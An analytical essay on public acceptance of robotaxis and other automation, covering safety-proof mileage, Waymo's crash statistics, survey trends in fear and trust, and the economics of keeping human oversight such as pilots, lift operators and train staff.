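In medicine, patients may doubt that software can recognise what is unusual about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people resisted medical AI even when it was as accurate as a human provider, and that those who considered themselves more unusual resisted it more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or asked about care for somebody else. Those two results fit this explanation better than a general dislike of computers. They also suggest that publishing an average accuracy rate won't reassure patients who believe the average doesn't apply to them.

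### How many miles would prove that a car is safe enough?

Even if everyone agreed on a value of *k*, it would take a long time to show that a car had reached it. Suppose human drivers cause 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American rate, and people demand *k* = 5. The car's rate must then be no higher than 0.25.

The strongest possible record is one with no deaths at all. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). Engineers can rule out a rate, with 95 percent confidence, if a car with that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

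e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln(20) ≈ 3

n ≈ 3 / r

This is called the rule of three. A rate of 0.25 per 100 million miles is 2.5 per billion, so the cars must drive about 1.2 billion miles without a death (3 ÷ 2.5). If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

| Demanded safety factor | Highest acceptable deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
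|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 240 million | 380 million |
| 2 | 0.625 | 480 million | 760 million |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 10 | 0.125 | 2.4 billion | 3.8 billion |

A car that only just met the k = 5 target would cause three deaths, on average, in 1.2 billion miles, so it would have a 5 percent chance of passing the test. A car would have to be about 22 times as safe as a human driver to have an even chance of passing, so anyone who demands this kind of proof that a car is five times as safe is in effect demanding a much safer car.

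Shariff and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, that proving self-driving cars safe enough could take well over a billion miles of driving. Test cars alone could not realistically cover that distance, so the public has to start riding before anyone can be sure the cars are safe enough. Robotaxis are now common enough to cover it. With half a million rides a week and about 8 miles of driving per ride, as in California, Waymo's fleet would take between five and six years to drive 1.2 billion miles, starting from zero. A fleet five times as large would take a little over a year.

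Bolder riders can supply those early miles, because *k* varies from person to person. In the second American study, 19 of the 449 people asked about self-driving cars would have ridden in one that ranked among the country's worst drivers.

Counting injuries instead of deaths would provide evidence sooner. *Society Won't Accept Driverless Cars Without A Serious Safety Net* cites government figures of 39,254 deaths and 2.4 million injuries on American roads in 2024, or about 61 injuries for each death. At that ratio, about 20 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a fivefold improvement in the injury rate. But a car that prevents many minor collisions at city speeds may not prevent deaths as well. The comparison must also use similar roads, and a major software update can make earlier miles less relevant.

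### Does waiting for safer cars cost lives?

Kalra and another RAND researcher, Groves, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect cars would be deadly. They compared policies that would allow self-driving cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. The 10 percent policy saved the most lives, by hundreds of thousands over 30 years. Slightly safer cars would start preventing deaths immediately, and their time on the road would help engineers improve them sooner.

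The objection is that people might not ride in slightly safer cars, and that early crashes could discourage them from riding in better ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that a lenient policy may therefore backfire. Shariff and colleagues add that early reluctance could be hard to reverse, and cite attacks on self-driving cars after one operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Introducing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers could lead to more deaths than it prevents if their crashes delay the adoption of much safer cars. Suppose that cars 10 percent safer than human drivers do a tenth of American driving for ten years. With about 39,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent roughly 390 deaths annually, or 3,900 in total. Suppose also that later cars are 90 percent safer and do half of all driving, preventing about 17,600 deaths a year. If early crashes delayed that later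 stage by three months, about 4,400 more people would die, which is more than the early cars had saved.

The same arithmetic can favour early deployment. If ten years of experience brought the safer cars forward by only three months, the number of lives saved would more than double. The lives that the first cars save directly are therefore a small part of the argument. It matters more whether putting them on the road speeds up or slows down the arrival of much safer cars that people will use. RAND's case is strong if the cars improve quickly with experience and the public is forgiving, but surveys about imaginary cars can't show how forgiving people will be.

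### Is it a mistake to demand so much safety?

Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi would probably have called a high *k* a mistake. In *Risk within reason* (1990), they argued that society often gives too much weight to hard-to-estimate risks from new technologies and does too little about familiar ones, such as driving. Someone who turns down a car that is three times as safe and then takes a taxi with an average driver triples their risk of dying on that trip.

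Many people also don't know how dangerous human drivers are. Suraci reports that 92 percent of DG Cities' respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. Someone who wants machines to do no worse than that guess is unknowingly requiring them to be 2.6 times as safe as humans. Research may reinforce this misperception. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers usually ask people how risky they find self-driving cars and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them.

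But a high *k* can be reasonable if people don't trust the safety claim. Suppose a company claims that its car is *c* times as safe as a human driver. A passenger believes the claim with probability *p*, and otherwise expects the car to be three times as dangerous as a human. If the passenger only wants the car to be no riskier than a human on average, then:

p/c + 3(1 − p) ≤ 1

| Chance that the claim is true | How many times safer the company must claim the car is |
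|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 70% | 7 |
| 65% | No claim is enough |

This passenger has no prejudice against machines but still demands a sevenfold improvement at 70 percent confidence. At 65 percent, they would refuse even a car the company called perfectly safe. Better evidence would help such a passenger more than a bolder claim. Participants in the British workshops similarly distrusted information from manufacturers and put the most faith in independent certification and data on real-world safety.

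Lack of control can also justify some caution. A sober, attentive driver in a modern car may be much safer than the average, which includes drunk and reckless drivers, and so could be at greater risk in a machine that is only slightly safer than average. This reason is weaker when the choice is between a robotaxi and a taxi, because the passenger drives neither.

A high *k* is harder to defend as a law than as a personal choice. A nervous passenger who waits for a car five times as safe mainly affects their own risk. A law requiring the same would ban a car four times as safe, even for people who want to ride in it, and would leave pedestrians exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous. Those pedestrians may prefer the machine. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists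 viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did.

If doubt is the main reason for a high *k*, the demand should fall as evidence accumulates, but fear may last longer. The Korean experiments found signs of both. When the self-driving taxi was only as safe as the average driver, people trusted it less than a human driver. When it was five times as safe, they trusted it about as much (6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for the human), but they still felt more fear and dread about riding in it (5.4, compared with 3.5).

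## Has acceptance followed the safety record?

The Koreans who read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver were considering a hypothetical car. Waymo's cars now have a real record that is about as good, at least for injuries. If acceptance tracked safety, it would rise as a system's measured risk fell, and a crash would lower it roughly in proportion to how much the crash changed the evidence about risk. People would also trust safer systems more than riskier ones. They could learn about the record from the news, friends or their own rides, without reading crash reports.

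### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

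| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | How many times lower Waymo's rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 19 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 5.5 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 5.6 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 13 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 7 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 5 |

Waymo's cars have 95 percent fewer serious injuries and 82 percent fewer injuries overall than human drivers. People in Tianjin set a standard of 2.4 times as safe as human drivers, which Waymo already exceeds for injuries.

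Three serious crashes is a small number, and luck could have kept it low. A fleet with three crashes could plausibly have a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. Even at 8.8, its rate would be less than a sixth of the human rate.

Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, which is a reason for caution. However, they use crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and check the results.

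Some of the researchers' choices make Waymo look better. The researchers raise the human count of injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the count would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside to get hurt. That probably explains little of the difference, because Waymo also has 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

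The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It does cite a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into a construction zone in November. Analysts have raised the further limit that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

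Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.4 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet that was twice as safe would cause 1.7 on average, and two deaths would be unsurprising in either case. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figures but, for this reason, does not compare them separately.

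The record has also improved over time. In an earlier analysis, Waymo counted 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The roughly 200 million miles since added about 46 more, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark barely changed, so the cars seem to have become safer, although Waymo has added cities and may have revised its methods. The reduction in serious-injury crashes has been more stable. Waymo reported 92 percent at 170 million miles, and its *From the road* (2026) reports 94 percent at 220 million.

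### Did fear fall as the record improved?

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The market research company JD Power measures confidence on its own index from 0 to 100.

| Survey year | AAA: afraid to ride | JD Power index |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | – |
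| 2019 | about 75% | – |
| 2021 | 54% | 42 |
| 2022 | 55% | 39 |
| 2023 | 68% | 37 |
| 2024 | 66% | 39 |
| 2025 | about 60% | – |
| 2026 | – | 39 |

Fewer people were afraid of self-driving vehicles in 2021 than in 2025, although robotaxis had almost no safety record in 2021. Even a comparison that Waymo's researchers published in 2024 covered only 7.1 million driverless miles. The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from Teslarati (2024), and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* gives the 2025 result for an AAA club.

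Fear of self-driving cars has fallen since 2023, which fits a little better with the idea that acceptance follows the safety record. The share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in 2025, but Kelley Blue Book reports that it had been 15 percent in 2022 and that AAA surveyed only 888 adults in 2025.

JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that its confidence index was 39 in both 2024 and 2026, while the share of people who could correctly define full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent. These results are compatible because people can learn that a fully automated car never needs a driver without learning how often such cars crash.

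The index is also a poor measure of whether people would take a robotaxi. It combines seven questions, including whether people would buy a self-driving car and whether they are comfortable with driverless trucks carrying goods. JD Power surveys only vehicle owners, and people who don't own a car may have the most use for a taxi.

Other surveys don't show growing confidence either. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered fully driverless vehicles the safest option on the road fell from 18 percent in 2018 to 13 percent in October 2025. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which draws on an annual survey, shows that comfort with robotaxis and trust in fully automated cars to prevent crashes both declined from 2019 to 2025.

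The foundation also asked 316 drivers, in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. About 35 percent chose a lower level the second time, and 23 percent chose a higher one. The sample wasn't representative, but the same people answered both times, so a change in respondents can't explain the shift.

Stated acceptance has therefore not followed the safety record over time. The number of rides has grown quickly, but Waymo was also adding cars and cities, so the growth doesn't show that people responded to the crash figures.

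### What happened after well-known crashes?

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that the share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars in AAA's surveys fell from 78 to 63 percent during 2017 and then rose again. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, gives the figure for that spring as 73 percent. The ten-point rise can't be attributed to Tempe alone, because several crashes had been widely reported, two of them fatal. The 15-point fall the year before had happened without any crash record to justify it.

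How much a death should change people's minds depends on how far the cars have driven. If self-driving test cars had covered 10 million miles in total by March 2018, one death would be a bad sign, because human drivers would cause about 0.13 deaths over that distance. A ten-point rise in fear would then not be obviously excessive, though it would make less sense to hold Uber's crash against every other company's cars. Michigan Public (2019) reports that about three quarters of people were still afraid a year later, which AAA's head of automotive engineering blamed on media coverage of crashes.

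Opinion moved much less after the next major case. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The share of respondents to AAA's survey who were afraid of self-driving cars was 68 percent in early 2023 and 66 percent in early 2024. The J.D. Power index rose from 37 in July 2023 (J.D. Power, *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles*, 2023) to 39 in August 2024 (Boor, Rizk and colleagues, *Riding into the Future*, 2024).

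Confidence could have dropped and recovered between the two JD Power surveys, and JD Power added a question to its index in 2024, which may affect the comparison. But AAA's large jump in fear, from 55 to 68 percent, came before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. National opinion hardly changed after the accident, and the most serious consequence for Cruise was that California suspended its driverless permits that month.

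Waymo has had no case as notorious as Cruise's. The AAA Foundation lists incidents in which robotaxis passed stopped school buses, drove through an active police scene and made illegal U-turns, and suggests that coverage of them may have made people doubt the technology. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such incidents seldom appear in Waymo's safety figures, which measure crashes, but people who worry about them are responding to a real problem.

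JD Power conducted its 2026 survey in April, after all these incidents, and its index had not moved since 2024. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo got worse during 2026, while the share who would consider using it grew. The two changes could come from different people. Someone in Boston may think less of Waymo after reading about a blocked ambulance, while someone in Dallas starts to consider it because the service has just opened there. Waymo said in August that it had carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston since February.

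A muted reaction to a new crash is reasonable now that the safety record is so long. One more serious-injury crash would raise Waymo's count from three to four and lower its reduction in such crashes from 95 to 93 percent. But opinion has barely responded to hundreds of millions of miles of good results either, so people may be paying little attention to the evidence in either direction. The reaction in 2018 is the strongest evidence among these cases that acceptance follows the safety record, but even then people judged the whole industry by a few cars.

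### Does riding in a robotaxi change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a robotaxi are far more positive about autonomous vehicles than people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala found that 72 percent of past riders would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. Bishop reports a similar gap in the Pew survey.

People who are already comfortable are also more likely to take a ride, which could account for the whole gap. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 7 percent of adults had ridden. The figures above imply that about 20 percent of comfortable people had ridden, compared with 2.6 percent of the rest. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride. That is plausible, because ridership differs even more between younger and older adults.

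In JD Power's first robotaxi study, 47 percent of riders said they gained trust during the ride, 51 percent said they already had high trust and kept it, and 2 percent said they lost trust, according to CBT News. These answers suggest that both explanations are partly right, since many riders trusted the cars beforehand and many others came to trust them more by riding. But riders had to remember how they felt before the ride. JD Power (2023) also describes them as early adopters of new technology, and reluctant people might react differently. A better study would offer free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and then survey both halves.

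Living near robotaxis may also increase acceptance. JD Power (2024) found that 76 percent of riders were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 percent of people nationally who had never ridden. The samples were 733 people in five cities and 3,000 nationwide (Automotive Dive, 2024).

The 14-point difference between non-riders in those cities and elsewhere doesn't prove that seeing robotaxis makes people more confident, because companies launch in big cities, where people are keener anyway. In July 2025 the Marist Poll found that 31 percent of big-city residents were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14 percent in suburbs and 3 percent in small towns. But the most enthusiastic people in a served city soon become riders and are no longer counted among non-riders, so the 34 percent figure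 could understate the effect of seeing robotaxis.

A good local safety record can have little effect on public opinion. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars have driven 67.1 million miles without a serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. Yet only 9 percent of Los Angeles County residents considered autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026), based on a survey of 1,280 people between February and May.

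That was the lowest score for any form of transport, but Uber and Lyft scored only 12 percent, and the difference could have been due to chance. Residents also rated private cars (27 percent) above buses (19 percent), although bus passengers are much less likely to die per mile. Their ratings therefore don't follow crash risk even when humans do all the driving. They felt safer from harassment or crime in a driverless car than in an Uber, by 23 to 17 percent, so some people may choose Waymo for a reason its crash statistics don't measure.

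Riding in a robotaxi could make people more comfortable with it without telling them much about its crash risk. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A robotaxi ten times as dangerous would have one every 26,500 miles, so a passenger on a five-mile trip would still arrive without an injury crash more than 99.9 percent of the time. Riders can notice harsh braking or erratic driving, but they can't tell a very safe car from a fairly dangerous one by counting uneventful trips.

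### Do drivers trust driver assistance on weaker evidence?

Many new cars have Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The AAA Foundation found that drivers' trust in Level 2 to prevent crashes rose between 2019 and 2025, while their trust in cars that drive themselves fell. In 2025, 47 percent were very or extremely concerned about a malfunction in a Level 2 car, compared with nearly 81 percent for a fully automated one. Confusion about the terms doesn't fully explain the gap, because the foundation showed respondents a video explaining the levels and counted only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it.

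The safety evidence doesn't justify such a large difference. The foundation cites research suggesting that Level 2 systems can improve safety, but only if drivers use them properly. It also cites studies in which drivers often switched the systems off or did other things while the car steered. Waymo, by contrast, can count every mile and every reported injury crash and compare them with a local benchmark.

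Driver assistance is also harder to evaluate. Its crash rate depends on the driver as well as the software, and drivers may use it mostly on easy roads. A fair comparison would need the same people driving on the same roads with and without it.

A sensible reason to prefer Level 2 is that drivers can take over if the system makes a mistake. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 Americans in May, 72 percent considered a car they drove themselves safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 8 percent thought the opposite. People with that much faith in their own driving will want to stay in control. Their trust in Level 2 is therefore partly trust in themselves, and it is justified only if they keep watching the road.

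Some people don't know that driver-assistance systems need supervision. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22 percent of Americans in AAA's 2023 survey expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. In the same survey, 68 percent were afraid of self-driving cars. People can fear autonomous cars and still trust a system that isn't autonomous to drive unsupervised.

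JD Power found similar misunderstandings that year. People were willing to do the same things, such as texting or searching online, in a Level 2 car, which requires constant attention, as in a Level 3 car, which does not. Boor and colleagues add that using driver assistance makes people more comfortable with automation but doesn't necessarily improve their understanding of it. In their 2024 survey, 16 percent believed they could already buy or lease a fully self-driving car.

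These surveys show that trust can grow through everyday use without good evidence of safety, but they measure only what people believe and say they would do, not how many crashes overtrust causes. Michigan Public reports that people who had used features such as lane departure warnings were 70 percent more likely to say they would ride in a fully self-driving car, though using those features gives people almost no evidence about whether a robotaxi is safe. AAA treats such familiarity as a way to win people over.

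Public attitudes to driverless trains fit better with the idea that acceptance follows safety. The AAA Foundation found that comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose between 2019 and 2025 and was higher than for any other vehicle, including buses and robotaxis. Trains run on fixed tracks, and automating them doesn't require predicting what a cyclist will do, so people have good reason to worry less about them. Across these systems, people distinguish between easier and harder jobs for a machine, but they trust driver assistance more than the evidence supports.

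### Do safety statistics persuade people?

Experimental results are mixed. Safety figures swayed the Koreans rating a taxi and the American patients choosing a clinic, who read about the system they would use. The figures had little effect on participants in Vance's study, who had to judge a passenger plane by the safety record of cargo flights.

Participants in all these experiments were given the safety record and asked to take it as true. Most Americans seem either not to know Waymo's record or not to believe it. In YouGov's May poll, 7 percent thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, 65 percent chose the human driver and 12 percent saw no difference. Thirty-eight percent thought driverless cars had become safer over the past five years, while 22 percent thought they had become less safe.

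YouGov didn't name a company, and Waymo's results don't prove that other companies' cars are safe. Someone thinking of a rival could reasonably have chosen the human driver. Still, Waymo provides most driverless rides in the United States, so its record should count for a lot.

People haven't become steadily more optimistic about how driverless cars will affect road deaths and injuries either. In May 2026, 34 percent expected widespread use to increase the number of people killed or injured, and 21 percent expected it to reduce the number. The figures were 34 and 18 percent in one earlier YouGov poll, and 42 and 16 percent in another.

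Acceptance could therefore depend on how safe people think the technology is and still not follow the safety record that researchers measure. If so, either the evidence isn't reaching people or they don't trust it. Many people learn about the record from Waymo, which profits if they believe it, so an independent body that published the same figures might persuade more of them.

But at least 17 percent of adults in the May poll had ridden in a driverless car, or were willing to, without believing that it was as safe as an average human driver. Four percent had already ridden in one and another 32 percent said they definitely or probably would, but only 19 percent considered one at least as safe as an average human driver.

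Riders may want things other than safety from a driverless taxi. When YouGov asked about the advantages of one, 45 percent mentioned not having to tip, 40 percent its availability at all hours and 34 percent not having to talk to anyone. Only 17 percent mentioned fewer accidents. A robotaxi company with a much worse safety record than Waymo's could offer the first three just as well, and its passengers probably wouldn't notice the difference in safety from their own trips.

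## Which forms of oversight do users' preferences keep in place?

Robotaxi passengers may not know the car's crash record, but they can see whether anyone is in the driver's seat. If enough customers insist on having a person there, a company may keep paying for one even when the car drives just as well alone. Laws, unions and business partners can also lead companies to keep people in place, sometimes all at once.

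### Seven layers of oversight

| Layer | What it does | Can users see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Person on board | Takes over, stops the vehicle or helps passengers | Yes |
| Emergency stop | Lets someone on board halt the machine | Yes |
| Professional sign-off | A doctor or other expert approves a decision before it takes effect | Sometimes, though a patient may see only a name on a prescription |
| Remote assistance | Staff elsewhere advise or direct a vehicle that asks for help | Rarely |
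| Certification | A regulator examines the system before it enters service | Only as a label or a news story |
| Incident reporting | The company tells a regulator about crashes and other failures | Only if someone publishes the reports |
| Continuous monitoring | Staff or software watch the system's performance for signs of trouble | No |

Customers can know about a layer of oversight without seeing it. Most airline passengers assume there are two pilots, even though both sit behind a locked door. But passengers may not hear about plans for smaller crews. In Redbridge's 2023 poll, only 21 percent of Australians had known about the push for them.

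Incident reporting is much harder for users to follow. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to federal regulators to ask about the safety statistics Tesla publishes for its driver-assistance software. Those statistics include crashes up to five seconds after the software switches off, while the federal reporting rule covers crashes up to 30 seconds after, a difference few car buyers would know to ask about.

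### When is a layer worth its cost?

A company gains from keeping an oversight layer if it would otherwise lose customers (C), pay for accidents (A) or face legal penalties (P). It keeps the layer when those savings add up to more than the layer's cost (K):

C + A + P > K

Suppose a second pilot costs $600 on a two-hour flight that earns $15,000. If removing the pilot drives away 5 percent of passengers, the airline loses $750 to save $600, so it keeps the pilot even if no law requires one and removing the pilot wouldn't affect accidents. Now suppose a taxi attendant costs $25 an hour and the car earns $60. Even if removing the attendant drives away 20 percent of riders, the company loses only $12 an hour to save $25, so it removes the attendant.

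| | Second pilot | Taxi attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $15,000 a flight | $60 an hour |
| Cost of the person | $600 | $25 |
| Customers who would leave | 5% | 20% |
| Income lost | $750 | $12 |
| Loss of customers at which removal stops paying | 4% | 42% |

The taxi company could lose two fifths of its riders and still save money. The airline could lose only a far smaller share, because one pilot reassures a whole cabin and costs little per passenger, while a taxi attendant reassures only one or two people at a time. Passengers' preferences should therefore do more to keep staff on planes and trains than in taxis.

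Both examples treat lost income as lost profit. This is nearly right for the airline, since a plane costs almost as much to fly with a few more empty seats. A taxi company that loses a ride saves some electricity and wear. If it has a waiting list, as Waymo did in its newest cities, it may lose nothing, because another customer takes the car.

Preventing accidents can change whether the company keeps the attendant. If the attendant prevented one $10 million accident every million hours, that would be worth $10 an hour, which together with the $12 in fares would still fall short of the $25 wage. If the attendant prevented one every 500,000 hours, the total would be $32 and the company would keep the attendant. A ban on driverless rides would by itself be enough reason to keep the attendant, because removing the attendant would then cost the company the full $60 an hour.

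Users can reward a company only for oversight they know about. If 21 percent of the airline's passengers heard that it had removed the second pilot, and 5 percent of them stopped flying with it, the airline would lose about $158 a flight instead of $750, and removing the pilot would be profitable. A real airline could hardly keep such a change quiet, since pilots' unions would publicize it, but a company can cut its remote staff or its monitoring without any passenger noticing.

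### How lifts lost their operators

Lifts have already completed the change from human operators to automation. Inventors had developed push-button lifts by the 1890s, but big office buildings kept employing operators for another half century. Lee Gray, an architectural historian who studies lifts, told NPR in 2015 that early passengers would walk into an automatic lift and walk straight back out to ask where the operator was.

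Unease was only one reason for the delay. In busy buildings, operators and dispatchers also coordinated several lifts at once, and machines that could do this well became available only around 1950. Push-button lifts spread earlier in small buildings, where coordination was easier.

The operators' ability to strike also counted against them. In September 1945 about 15,000 lift operators, doormen and other building workers went on strike in New York, and many office workers couldn't get to their desks. Gray describes the strike as a turning point that made owners keen to automate. It raised K in the rule, because an owner who relied on operators now had to allow for the cost of another strike as well as the operators' wages.

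Several cheaper safeguards took over the operator's work. Interlocks stopped a lift from moving with its doors open, and inspectors checked the machinery. Passengers saw little of this, but they could see an emergency button and a telephone. Gray also describes how manufacturers used advertisements and recorded voices to put people at ease.

The economist James Bessen later found that lift operator was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census to disappear mainly because of automation. This fits the rule, because an operator was expensive for a single lift and few tenants would have moved offices to keep one. A few expensive apartment buildings in Manhattan still employ operators because their residents like the service and pay for it.

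Passengers' early discomfort didn't keep elevator operators in place once elevators could handle busy buildings without them and owners had a strong reason to save money. The alternative for most passengers was the stairs, and nobody seems to have measured how many would have refused to ride without an operator.

### Do passengers keep staff on driverless trains?

Trains should be a better case for users' power, since one attendant can reassure hundreds of people. In *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 519 people in 23 countries about four grades of automation. The first two grades have a driver in the cab, although at the second the train mostly drives itself. The third has no driver, but a member of staff travels on the train. The fourth needs no staff on board.

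| Grade of automation | Staff on the train | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, with little automation | 10% |
| 2 | Driver, who supervises an automatic train | 36% |
| 3 | Attendant, no driver | 47% |
| 4 | Nobody | 7% |

Ninety-three percent preferred to have someone on board. But when asked which train they would rather ride, 35 percent chose one with a human driver, 12 percent chose a driverless one and 53 percent had no preference. Most people would therefore be happy to board a driverless train, even if they would like an attendant on it.

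The respondents didn't have to accept a higher fare or less frequent service to get an attendant, though they rated lower prices and more frequent trains as very important benefits of automation. They were also young, with an average age of 37, and almost half came from southern Europe.

People who cared more about having staff on board were less likely to support driverless trains. Each extra point of importance on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a more supportive answer by about 0.6, which would lower an even chance to about 38 percent. Openness to screens, apps and other substitutes for staff was associated with more support and would raise an even chance to about 59 percent.

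Respondents rated one of those substitutes, getting information from displays, as highly as having an attendant who could drive the train (both 3.95 out of 5). Contact with remote staff by phone or app scored 3.45, and robots on the train scored only 2.77. Some of what people want from staff seems to be information, though the high score for displays doesn't mean they would give up the attendant for a screen.

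A layer of oversight can also help a railway gain public acceptance even if it has no function. Borsci and colleagues cite a study by Fraszczyk and Mulley in which more than 60 percent of participants wanted to keep a driver's cab on a fully autonomous train, even though it would have no practical use.

London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, runs trains that drive themselves, but it has kept a member of staff on each one to close the doors, check tickets and drive the train if the automatic system fails. Passengers like having staff there, but the railway also needs them to close the doors, so it couldn't remove them without changing how the trains run. The ticket checks also bring in fares, which offset part of the staff's wages.

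Other railways let trains run with no staff on board. Lille's metro began doing this in 1983, followed by Vancouver's SkyTrain in the mid-1980s and line 14 of the Paris Métro in 1998. Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2002. These systems still have staff in control rooms and stations, and some send staff through the trains.

Paris also converted an existing line, Line 1, which opened in 1900. Driverless trains gradually replaced those with drivers in 2011 and 2012, after the operator had installed doors along the platform edges. The doors stop people from falling onto the track, a danger drivers once had to watch for. Line 1 has remained one of the busiest lines in the city.

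The rule explains these cases only if few passengers leave when the staff go. Suppose a metro train earns $1,000 an hour and an attendant costs $40. Removing the attendant saves nothing if 4 percent of passengers stay away, the same threshold as for the second pilot. Metros cross large cities quickly and cheaply, so most passengers probably have no alternative good enough to make them give up the train over this. Far more than 4 percent might prefer an attendant and still take the train without one.

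Londoners' answers fit this history. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. Most therefore don't treat staff as a condition of riding. Many Londoners also know the Docklands railway, so they are judging something familiar.

The same public is much warier of cars. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars* reports that most Londoners are uncomfortable with them too, though they tend to think such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

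### Why did robotaxi companies take the person out of the car?

Companies have removed safety monitors from robotaxis, even though people might insist more strongly on having someone on board if they are warier of cars than of trains. According to The Verge, Waymo started with a few cars, safety monitors and a waiting list, then gradually removed the monitors and opened the service to everyone. It provided more than 14 million paid rides in 2025.

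The rule predicts this for a taxi, because the attendant's wage takes up so much of the income. Waymo also risked little by losing nervous riders while it had a waiting list of willing ones. But its growth doesn't show that no riders left when it removed the monitors, since new riders could have made up for those who did.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. On 22 January 2026, it started offering rides in a few cars without one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

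Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* describes video of black Teslas following the supposedly unsupervised cars, with the safety monitors inside the black Teslas. Following a robotaxi in a second car costs more than sitting in the first one, so Tesla can't have done this to save money. It also didn't reassure passengers unless they noticed the car behind them. Tesla may have wanted to test the cars without a monitor inside while keeping help close by, or to announce rides with nobody in the front seats as soon as it could.

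Tesla saw some advantage in an empty front seat. Passengers may have found it exciting, and Elon Musk had been promising investors driverless cars for years. Oversight that customers can see may therefore hurt a company that wants to look advanced. The simple version of the rule ignores this.

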